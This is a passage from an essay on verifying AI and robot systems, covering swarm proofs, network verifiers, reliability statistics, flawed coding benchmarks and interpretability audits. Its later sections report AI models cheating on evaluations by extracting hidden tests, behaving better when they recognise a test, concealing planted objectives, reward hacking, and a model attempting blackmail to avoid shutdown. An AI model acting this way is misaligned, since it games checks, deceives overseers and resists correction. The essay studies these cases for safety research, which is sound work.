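*Computer Aided Formal Design of Swarm Robotics Algorithms* (Balabonski, Courtieu and colleagues, 2021) presents a proof about drones that keep a rescue team in contact with its base. The drones have limited radio range and relay messages to one another. The specification requires that an unbroken chain always links the base to the team and that no two drones collide. Balabonski and colleagues developed the specification and a family of rules alongside the proof that the rules satisfy it, using Coq, a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument.

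The proof uses an *invariant*, a statement that is true at the start and remains true after every step. Suppose drones have a range of 100 metres and can each move at most 5 metres per round. Two drones that start a round no more than 90 metres apart will still be in range at the end, whichever way they move. This kind of argument doesn't require listing every possible position, so it can cover a continuous plane and any number of drones. Balabonski and colleagues mention a proof that, for a related kind of robot model, no automatic procedure can determine safety for all swarm sizes. People can still find a proof for a particular set of rules, which is also consistent with Rice's theorem.

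The guarantee applies when the drones act in synchronised rounds, always complete their moves, never malfunction and detect every neighbour within range. The team must also start within reach, and the base must never run out of drones. Most of these conditions are reasonable for good equipment in clear air, but smoke, a hill or a flat battery could break the chain without contradicting the theorem.

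*Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team* (Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal, 2014) describes a program that derives the robots' rules from the desired result. The robots carry bricks and climb over the structure they are building. A robot can climb only one brick's height at a time and cannot squeeze a brick between two others, so a brick in the wrong place could make the structure impossible to finish.

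A person supplies the target structure, and before building starts, a compiler looks for a suitable system of one-way routes across it. If the compiler finds none, it rejects the target. Otherwise each robot receives the same routes and a rule for deciding, from the heights of the surrounding stacks, when it can add a brick. The robots need not communicate, because each can tell from the growing structure what the others have done. However many robots take part and whatever order they arrive in, they can never reach a partial structure they cannot finish.

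This guarantee assumes that robots read the brick heights correctly, place bricks in the intended positions, and keep working. Three real robots demonstrated the system. The guarantee is possible because the compiler accepts only structures that suit its method. The alpha algorithm's designer had no such way to translate "stay together" into rules for each robot.

### What verifiers can prove about neural networks

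Nobody chooses a trained network's weights with a proof in mind, but the weights are fixed once training ends. Most verifiers then prove that the output stays within certain limits for every input in a given region. For example, a verifier might prove that the network gives the same label to every picture that differs from a particular photograph by less than 1% in each pixel.

A tiny network illustrates the method. It takes a number x between −1 and 1 and has two hidden units, h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x). Its output is h₁ + h₂, and the property to prove is that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each unit lies between 0 and 1, so adding their maximums gives an upper limit of 2, which is too high to prove the property. The verifier then splits the problem into two cases. If x is zero or more, h₂ is zero, and if x is negative, h₁ is zero. The output is at most 1 in both cases, so the property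 holds.

The first limit was too high because it was calculated as if both units could be active at once, which is impossible. Splitting into cases fixes this, but each unit that might be on or off can double the number of cases, so 300 such units could produce 2³⁰⁰. Good verifiers avoid most of these by calculating tighter limits and splitting only where necessary.

In 2017 Katz and colleagues proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden units each. VNN-COMP, an annual competition between verifiers, has since included much larger networks, such as VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The tests on VGG-16 ranged from changes to a single pixel to slight changes across the whole picture. The number of parameters is a poor guide to what a verifier can establish, because difficulty also depends on how much the input may vary. If only one pixel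 may change, most hidden units cannot switch between on and off, so a huge network may be easier to check than a small one with a wide range of inputs.

Each of these proofs also covers only one photograph, and it does not show that the photograph's original label was right. Language models are even harder to verify. Nobody has a formula for identifying the answers that would mislead a user, so the verifier has no output region to check.

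### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes building the missing formal pieces. The approach needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and the safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. The proof may establish a limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

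They argue that testing is weak protection when a single failure could be catastrophic. A system may pass every test and still fail in a situation the testers did not foresee, while a proof covers every situation in the model. Their approach also doesn't require anyone to understand how a large network works internally. An untrusted AI could propose a control program or a plan, and people would use it only if it came with a proof. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so the checker can be small and simple even if the AI is large and complex.

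The main objection is that this still requires a world model and a specification, which are the hardest parts to produce. The alpha algorithm supports the objection. Its rules fit in a few lines and its world was a 25-square grid, yet experts disagreed about how to represent the passage of time and got different verdicts. Farrell, Luckcuck and Fisher (2018), in *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods*, observe that formal models of robots often ignore the environment or assume that it is static and known in advance, and that attempts to make models more realistic often make them too large to verify. A world model for an AI that advises people or does biological research would have to cover human behaviour or the chemistry of cells.

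The risk from errors in the world model can easily be far larger than the risk that the proof allows. Suppose a proof limits the chance of harm to one in a million if the world model is right, but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in some important way. The overall chance of harm could then be as high as about 1%, and proving a tighter limit would barely reduce it.

Supporters can reply that a model can be cautious rather than exact, allowing for more outcomes than are really possible, and that AI may help people write and criticise models. These replies are most convincing where engineers already have reliable equations and agree on what counts as dangerous, as with aircraft separation or an electricity grid. They are much less convincing for a general-purpose assistant, for which the framework is so far more a research programme than a method.

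### Proofs of the wrong statement

Even with a perfect model, a proof establishes only the property that was specified. The property for the alpha algorithm requires each robot to keep regaining a neighbour. Dixon and colleagues point out that a swarm of four could split into two pairs that drive apart forever, and every robot would still satisfy it. The property worked for three robots because a group of three cannot split without leaving one robot alone. Balabonski and colleagues' specification avoids this kind of gap by requiring a chain through the whole group.

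A statement can also be true whatever rules the robots follow, so proving it is no evidence that the rules work. On a 3 × 3 grid with joined edges, every square is next to every other, so robots with a range of one square are always connected. A checker will therefore report "true" even if the rules make the robots drive at random. Formal methods researchers call a proof *vacuous* when it succeeds because the condition it depends on can never arise, and this result is nearly as uninformative.

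Such gaps matter more when an AI system writes both the code and the proof. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and a proof checker would correctly accept the one-line proof. Requiring the output to contain exactly the same items as the input rules this program out. If developers train a model by rewarding accepted proofs, the specification is the proxy, and with the first specification the model can earn full reward without learning to sort. For much the same reason, GenProg's patches passed their tests by deleting features.

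Letting the model write the specification as well does not solve the problem. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gave language models 189 programming tasks in Lean, a language for programs and machine-checked proofs, and tested whether their specifications allowed wrong answers or excluded right ones. The best model avoided both faults in only about half of the tasks. Models have improved quickly since then, so the figure is probably out of date, but it shows that a well-formed specification can still be wrong.

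*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025), another Lean benchmark, uses a stricter test. A model must write a specification and prove it equivalent to a hidden one written by people. This catches specifications that are too weak, but only where somebody has already written a good one. For new software, an easier check is to test whether the specification accepts obviously wrong answers. If it accepts an empty list as the sorted form of 3, 1, 2, a proof that a program meets it doesn't show that the program sorts correctly.

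## Testing for behaviour that nobody wrote down

A proof checker may accept a sorting program that always returns an empty list, but anyone who runs it once will see that the numbers are missing. Running a system can reveal faults that aren't covered by any requirement, as long as somebody compares the result with what the system was meant to do. Testers can also examine the real machine instead of a model, but their tests cover only the runs they try.

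### Five robots and a fire exit

Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, tested one swarm in two simulations and then with physical robots at the University of Bristol. Five robots had to collect three carriers (platforms for coats and bags) in a square cloakroom 3.7 metres across. Each robot wandered at random, steering round walls and other robots, until it found a carrier. It then drove underneath, lifted the carrier, and wandered on in the same way until it reached a deposit zone along the right-hand wall.

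There was a fire exit in the bottom left-hand corner, and the requirements included these:

- No robot may enter the red zone, an area of 85 by 185 cm at the exit.
- No more than one robot at a time may enter the amber zone, a 50 cm margin around the red one.
- Fewer than 10% of the robots may be stationary outside the deposit zone, where "stationary" means not having moved for over ten seconds. One robot in five is already 20%, so in this swarm no robot may stop there for that long.

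The team ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulation, 10 in a detailed one that included friction, collisions and noise, and five with physical robots. Each trial lasted 200 seconds. Robots entered the red zone in all three settings.

| Average time per trial | Detailed simulation | Physical robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s |
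| A single robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s |

The violation is not very surprising, because the robots wandered at random with no instruction to avoid the exit, and the red zone takes up about 11% of the floor. If five robots were scattered over the room at random, at least one would be in the red zone for about 91 of every 200 seconds. The actual figures are lower, probably in part because the robots started on the far side of the room. A calculation like this could have predicted the failure, but not how far the simulation would differ from reality.

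The difference between behaviour in a simulation and in the physical world is called the *reality gap*. The physical robots ran the same code as the detailed simulation, so the program does not explain why they spent so much longer near the exit. Some of the difference may be due to chance, since the robots move at random and there were only ten trials of one kind and five of the other. Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest that the difference might shrink over many more trials, which would be too expensive with physical robots. But more trials would remove only the part due to chance, not any error in the simulated physics.

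Measurement errors may also have contributed. Cameras tracked markers on top of the robots, but a carrier could block their view of a robot underneath it. They recorded positions 79% to 90% of the time, and the longest gap for one robot was 22.8 seconds. For each second, the team used the available reading closest in time, so if a robot disappeared near the exit, its time there could be overestimated or underestimated.

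### A formal model made from averages

Abeywickrama and colleagues also checked a formal model of the swarm with PRISM, a model checker that can calculate probabilities. They drew its contents from the simulations, averaging the data over all the trials, taking one reading per second, and sorting the probabilities of activities such as searching into five bands. PRISM then produced a run in which a robot entered the red zone at step 11, about eleven seconds after the start.

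This counterexample is not independent evidence, because the violation was already in the simulation data. Finding no violation would also have been weak evidence, because the model averages across trials. If two robots are in the amber zone at second 50 of one trial and none are there at second 50 of another, the average is one robot, which meets the requirement even though the first trial broke it. A robot that blocked the exit for the whole of one trial in 1,000 would add only 0.2 seconds to the average time the exit is blocked. The averaged model can therefore describe the swarm's typical behaviour, but it cannot show that every run is safe.

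It did help the team notice something the requirements didn't cover. In the simple simulation, robots were avoiding obstacles more often than they were searching, lifting or delivering. Abeywickrama and colleagues worried that the swarm could end up doing nothing else, and planned to add random time limits to the avoidance behaviour.

### How much a clean record shows

Suppose the robots had kept clear of the exit in every trial. If a system fails in each independent trial with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

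(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which holds when p is small. If p were larger than 3/n, the chance of a clean record would be less than 5%. Statisticians therefore call 3/n a 95% upper bound on p, and they call the formula the *rule of three*.

| Trials without a violation | 95% upper bound on the chance of one per trial |
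|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The first two values come from the exact equation, because 3/n is too rough for so few trials. Even if five trials with physical robots had shown no violation, the robots could still have violated the requirement in almost half of all trials. A single violation, however, was enough to show that a "never" requirement had not been met.

If a system runs continuously and fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, its chance of running for t hours without a failure is e^(−λt), which falls to 5% when t is about 3/λ. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once per billion hours therefore takes about three billion hours without a failure, which is 340,000 years for one machine or 34 years for 10,000 machines running at once.

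One failure per billion hours is an actual and sensible target for critical aircraft systems. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

In the same year, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* examined two ways of avoiding such long tests. One is to repair each fault that testing finds and extrapolate the improvement. For one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six repairs. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the required level, but the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years to appear.

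Another option is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails independently on one input in a million, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions on a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everybody. A test of reasonable length also can't establish that very reliable versions fail independently, because if two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing will probably not reveal it.

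Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, concluded that statistical methods could not feasibly establish such high reliability for software. In their view, engineers would have to either accept a lower requirement or stop measuring compliance by experiment, and neither option was attractive.

Littlewood and Strigini reach much the same conclusion by a different calculation. Someone who knows only that a program has run for t₀ hours without failure should give it a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of surviving another t hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, it has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 and only a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. Other evidence, such as proofs or the developers' past success, raises confidence but usually not by enough. A repair weakens the earlier evidence, since it may introduce a new fault. Retraining a neural network has a similar effect, because it can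 change every weight.

Computers have since made some long tests practical. A protection system that must respond correctly to a signal could be tested on three billion simulated signals in 35 days, at 1,000 a second. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledge this progress, but point out that the main doubts are then about the test equipment and the *oracle*, which decides whether an output is correct. Running the detailed cloakroom simulation a billion times would give a very precise estimate of the simulated red-zone time, but that estimate will still be too low if the simulation's physics is wrong. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the idea that their paper set a fixed numerical limit for all software, since what testing can establish depends on the system and the evidence available.

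### Searching for failures

The rule of three also shows how slow random testing is at finding rare faults. If one set of starting conditions in a million causes a failure, a tester needs about three million random trials for a 95% chance of seeing it. A *failure search* uses the result of each test to choose the next one, and can be much faster. For the town's traffic lights, which turn green only once three cars have queued, it could work like this:

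1. Simulate an hour of random traffic and record the longest time that any driver waits.
2. Add, remove or move one car, then simulate the hour again.
3. Keep the change if the longest wait has increased.
4. Repeat until the increases stop.

The search might start with a dozen cars on a side street, where the longest wait is four minutes. Removing cars tends to lengthen the wait, so the search gradually moves towards an hour in which one driver is stuck alone. Like Thompson's evolution of circuits, the search depends on a score that rewards small improvements.

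The choice of score matters as much here as in training. If the search scored conditions by the average wait, the quantity in the contract, it would probably find heavy traffic and miss the stuck driver. A strong search can also exploit errors in the simulator, for example by finding an hour in which two cars occupy the same space, so testers have to check its findings against the real system. Because the search favours unusual conditions, the number of failures it finds can't be used to estimate how often drivers will get stuck in practice.

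OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a failure search on language models. The search tested whether models had memorised the answers to SWE-bench Verified, a public set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. For each problem, GPT-5 received the official solution and had up to 15 turns to draw out any memorised details from another model. A judge model assessed each reply, and GPT-5 could change its approach in response. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of one problem and its solution after seeing only the problem's ID. In the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given away too much of the answer itself, since that could make the search falsely appear successful.

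### Checks without a correct answer

Testers often don't know what the correct output is. For instance, nobody may know the shortest route between two addresses in a large city, so a tester can't check a route planner's answer directly. But closing a road should never make the shortest route shorter. The tester can run the planner with the road open, run it again with the road closed, and report a fault if the second route is shorter.

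Checking relations between outputs in this way is called *metamorphic testing*. It would have revealed the CoinRun agent's unintended goal, because moving the coin should change where the agent goes. For the cloakroom, testers could rotate the whole room by 90 degrees, including the exit and the deposit zone. The average time near the exit should stay the same, apart from chance variation.

These checks can show that at least one output is wrong, but not that the outputs are right. A planner that answered "10 kilometres" for every journey would pass the road-closure test. Testers also have to think of the relation to check. In CoinRun, someone first had to consider that the agent might be heading for the end of the level.

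Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019), in *Autonomics*, recommend metamorphic testing for robots and vehicles, so that a thorough check of one situation can quickly give assurance about many others that differ slightly in their physical details. They also want tools that generate test situations automatically. With both methods, testers still need some idea of what would count as a fault.

### Reporting what no requirement mentions

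People watching a test sometimes notice a problem they were not looking for. Harel and colleagues give the example of a delivery vehicle that repeats its route so precisely that it wears away the grass. Its requirements might cover collisions, traffic rules and delivery, but not damage to grass. Once somebody notices the damage, the developers can vary the route or specify which surfaces the vehicle may use. They might also take advantage of the vehicle's predictability elsewhere.

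People currently discover such behaviour only by noticing it, and nobody can watch millions of simulated journeys. Harel and colleagues therefore propose detectors that would examine logs, video or sensor data and briefly describe behaviour that the specification and tests do not require, forbid or allow. For the delivery vehicle, a detector might usefully report that "successive journeys follow the same line to within one centimetre".

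They do not have a working design for this. Automatic detection seems to them impossible without an adequate specification of what counts as unexpected behaviour. It is not even clear how a person should record such an observation in a formal language.

Detection is also difficult because a specification leaves out nearly everything a system does, including how many times the vehicle's wheels turn on each journey and what sound its motor makes. A detector that reported every unmentioned pattern would be useless, so it has to select those that might interest somebody. Comparing a new version with an old one, or a vehicle with a human driver, would shorten the list but miss any fault common to both. The detector's designers must also choose what to record. If the log gives positions only to the nearest metre, no analysis of it can show that the vehicle keeps to a one-centimetre track.

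A reported pattern may also be a coincidence. Following Edmonds and Bryson, Fromm recommends treating claims about self-organising systems as scientific hypotheses and repeating the experiments. For the vehicle, the developers would predict how closely its next hundred journeys will follow the same line, then measure them. If the prediction holds, they can write a new requirement and test it in the ordinary way. I expect detectors to be most useful for finding patterns for people to investigate, rather than for certifying that nothing unexpected remains.

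### When the system can get round the test

Unlike a brake controller, a language model may change its behaviour because somebody is testing it, and then even the meaning of its score can become unclear. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model often cheated. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

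| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

How testers score cheating can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a long task. It succeeds honestly in two, fails honestly in three and cheats successfully in five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the tester excludes those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Only the last figure is above the 50% success rate that defines the time horizon.

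None of the three methods measures how well the model would have done without cheating. Scoring cheats as failures may underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Scoring them as successes gives it credit for cheating. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of METR's most informative long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide.

METR does not consider any of the three values a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of others, based on the long-term trend and on other results OpenAI had shared. That conclusion is reasonable, but it rests partly on information from the model's developer. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

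METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was open, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. METR might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. Good test results are therefore hard to interpret, since a well-behaved model and one that hides its misbehaviour can produce the same record. METR says that telling them apart requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

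### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also fail systems that do what people wanted. In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a description of a software problem and must change the code to fix it. Hidden tests then check the result. Of the benchmark's 500 problems, OpenAI examined 138 that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

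Some tests imposed requirements that the model had no fair way of knowing. In one problem, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. In another, the description covered one of three faults that the original programmers had fixed together, but the tests checked all three.

There are about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the set. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. Yet some models passed problems that were almost impossible to solve from the description. In one case, GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a detail from the software's later release notes. A higher score could therefore reflect better memory of the published answers rather than greater skill.

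OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents with a human reviewer identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers identified 249. Some tasks had tests that were too strict, while others had tests so weak that an incomplete solution could pass. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

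The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least ten percentage points of that score must have come from broken ones. The two audits also probably missed some faults. The first covered only problems that o3 often failed, so it was unlikely to find tests that accept bad solutions. The second fully reviewed only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged.

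### Hidden tests and recognised tests

*Held-out tests* are tests that developers keep out of a system's training and don't show it while it works. They deal with two of these problems, because a model cannot have memorised an answer that nobody has published, and a program such as GenProg cannot fit its patches to tests that it never runs. OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately, with trained reviewers judging the answers, though this is expensive.

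A secret test can still be wrong. The SWE-bench tests were hidden from the models while they worked, so a model could not find out that it had to use the name `get_annotation`. A test also may not stay secret. GPT-5.6 Sol found ways to extract hidden tests during the evaluation.

A system may also recognise that it is being tested without knowing the questions. METR observed substantial awareness of this kind in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the evaluation environment. The rule of three shows how much this could weaken a clean record. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and recognises a fraction r of them. Then only the other n(1 − r) tests provide evidence about its behaviour when it believes the work is real, and the upper bound becomes about

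3 / (n(1 − r))

| Share of 3,000 clean tests that the model recognises | 95% upper bound on misbehaviour in unrecognised tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| 90% | 1% |
| 99% | About 10% |
| All | No useful bound |

Testers rarely know how often a model recognises that it is being tested. They can count the cases in which its written reasoning mentions a test, but it may recognise others without saying so. Writing more tests of the same kind doesn't help if the model recognises them all.

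A better approach is to make tests harder to distinguish from ordinary work, such as by using real tasks and the tools customers use. Testers can also apply a metamorphic check by giving a model the same task with and without signs of an evaluation, such as a visible grader. Its behaviour should be the same in both cases. Anthropic's Hacker Opus, which behaved worse with a grader in view, would have failed. Passing is less informative than failing, because the testers may have removed only the signs they knew about.

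A system can behave differently when tested even if it doesn't understand testing. Ofria's self-copying programs, for example, evolved to do this in his test environment.

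## Looking inside the system and watching it in use

Because of underspecification, systems that pass the same tests may behave differently later, but inspecting their workings can reveal the difference in advance. Suppose one route planner calculates the shortest route and another looks up stored answers. A tester who read the code would know before any road closed that only the first could find a detour.

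Such differences are harder to find in trained networks, because nobody can read a network's weights like ordinary code. After safety training, the model that MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained to reward hack behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved as a coding agent. Anyone who tested it only in conversations would have passed it. Evidence about its internal workings might have distinguished it from a model that was safe in both settings.

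### Changing one part and measuring the effect

A network can contain a piece of information without using it for the task. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers change one component or hold it constant, leave the rest alone, and compare the behaviour before and after. Thompson did this when he clamped the cells of his evolved circuit. In a language model, the component is often a direction in the *activations*, the long lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next.

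Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used this approach on Anthropic's Claude models. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction for each token (a word or part of a word) in the model's vocabulary. Let h be an activation at a middle layer and z the resulting activation at the final layer, at the same position in the text or a later one. The lens averages the derivative ∂z/∂h over 1,000 texts. Since the final layer determines the model's output, this average indicates which small changes to h would make the model more likely to output a given token, now or later. Researchers can use these directions to read any activation as a ranked list of tokens that the model is disposed to output.

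One experiment went like this:

1. The model received the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens ranked "spider" highly, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer.
2. The researchers measured how far the activation extended along the "spider" and "ant" directions. Say the values were 5 and 1.
3. They exchanged the two values, making them 1 and 5, and left the rest of the activation unchanged.
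4. The remaining layers ran as usual, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

On 50 questions with a hidden middle step, swaps of this kind produced the answer matching the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the "spider" direction for "ant" took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swapping "8" for "6". This suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then uses it to find the number. If the "spider" direction simply contained some of the "8" direction, so that swapping it changed the answer directly, both swaps should work at the same layers.

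The same check gave a different result on another model. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, collects reviews of the work by outside experts whom Anthropic invited. One reviewer, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B with two collaborators. Swapping the middle step seemed to have a weak effect, but swapping the answer always worked better, so the experiment was not good evidence of a middle step in that model. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. The poetry and arithmetic experiments also failed, possibly because his team made errors or because Qwen is a weaker model. He still considers the paper's central claim well supported, partly because other experiments did replicate.

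A plausible explanation can also fail a causal test within a single model. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task was, but the model used this representation only for some tasks. After Gurnee and colleagues swapped it for "French", the model said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language. It still wrote in fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, so the representation was not what kept it writing in Spanish.

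### Searching for a planted objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether people could discover a hidden objective in a language model. They trained the model to believe that the reward models used in its training had certain biases, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. It learned to satisfy these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without being told the objective. Some could only query the model, while others could also examine its internals. Three of the four teams found the objective.

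The experiment showed that an audit can uncover an objective that a model has learned to hide. But four teams were too few to separate the value of internal access from the investigators' skill, and the same people cannot repeat the game once they know the answer.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent that could repeat an investigation many times. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including constant flattery and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They implanted each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods of training the model not to confess, which produced 56 models in total.

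The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, audited each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each audit with ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess described the planted behaviour.

| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Having the model continue plain text, without the chat format | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
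| None | 35.5% |
| Pushing the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals, but they worked this well only when a second AI model supplied a variety of prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the tools were no better than chat. One model had been given a planted behaviour, which was to give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. When asked to write the user's next message, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to identify the behaviour.

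Tools that examine or alter a model's internals helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. For these models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. When models had the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with the tools than with chat alone. The honesty tool did harm because it often made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false admissions.

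Useful internal evidence did not always lead to the right conclusion. One model had learned to write code that gave the expected answers to particular tests without solving the problem. A *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks activations into features that people can label, found a feature for the input and output formats of programming competitions. The agent responded by asking general coding questions and missed the behaviour. A better investigator might have done more with the same evidence, so the results depend on both the tool and the agent using it. They also don't show that outside access is always enough, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite another auditing game in which it was insufficient to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

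### What a planted behaviour can show

Researchers plant behaviours in a model so that they know what an auditor should find. If an auditor finds nothing in an ordinary model, nobody can tell whether there was nothing to find. With planted behaviours, researchers can count how many the auditor misses, and a method that misses most of them has clearly failed.

Success is harder to interpret, because training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small set of representations that are easy to read. A behaviour that develops gradually during ordinary training may leave traces that are more scattered. Training a model not to confess could make it harder to audit than a natural case, but nobody knows whether the two effects cancel out. The auditors in these games also know there is something to find, so their success rate does not measure how often they would report a problem in a harmless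 model.

Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to the model from Marks's auditing game, which had a hidden objective. They found "reward" or "bias" among the top 25 words even on unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a comparison model without that objective. The result is impressive, but they already knew which words to count. An auditor who didn't would have had to notice them among more ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant".

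They also examined MacDiarmid's reward-hacking model, which had first trained on documents describing specific hacks and then learned to hack through reinforcement learning. As the model began its answers to ordinary coding requests, the lens listed words such as "fake" and "secretly". Much of this signal was already present after the model trained on the documents, before reinforcement learning began. Reinforcement learning strengthened the signal, so the documents don't fully explain it, but a model that had learned to cheat without reading about cheating might show a weaker one.

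### Partial coverage and false alarms

The directions that the lens identifies account for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activations at any one time, but that figure exaggerates how much the lens misses. Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representations of concepts into the part the lens covers and the rest. The covered part contained only 6–7% of the variation, but swapping it for another concept's brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

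In those trials, the researchers asked the model to name something it had in mind. During more routine behaviour, the lens can miss information the model is using. When Claude continues a text with lines of fixed width, it has to track the length of each line. The lens showed no numbers while it did this, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. They acknowledge that a well-practised form of misbehaviour could also bypass the representations they can read. The lens also has a separate direction only for concepts that are a single token in the vocabulary, and the researchers cannot make sense of some of its lists.

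Nanda expects the lens to produce many false positives and recommends it more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. False positives are especially a problem when the behaviour is rare. Suppose one task in 10,000 involves deception, and an alarm detects 90% of those cases but also goes off in 1% of honest tasks. In a million tasks, it would flag 90 deceptive ones and about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct.

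The lens may help with models that recognise when they are being tested. In one test, an AI assistant learns that the executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, which by the rule of three would put the chance below about 1.7%. Gurnee and colleagues then removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". After that, the model said it was being tested in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 (7%). In most of the other runs, it still refused on ethical grounds.

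They conclude that recognising the test was one cause of the good behaviour. Nanda thinks there is probably a real effect but considers the experiment confounded, because removing the direction for a word also makes the model less likely to write it. A model that never writes "this is a test" may reason differently afterwards. Preventing the model from writing those words while leaving its activations alone could separate the two effects. If blackmail rose just as much, the internal representations would explain little of the increase.

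Developers can also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This reasoning is often informative, but it may leave out things that influenced the answer.

### A monitor and a fallback controller

*Runtime verification* checks a system during use, whereas inspection and testing mostly take place before people rely on it. A monitor compares each run, as it happens, with a stated property. If the system is about to violate the property, the monitor can hand control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) lists a tool called RV-BIP that generates monitors from formal descriptions of the robot and the monitor. Its developers used an autonomous rover as their example.

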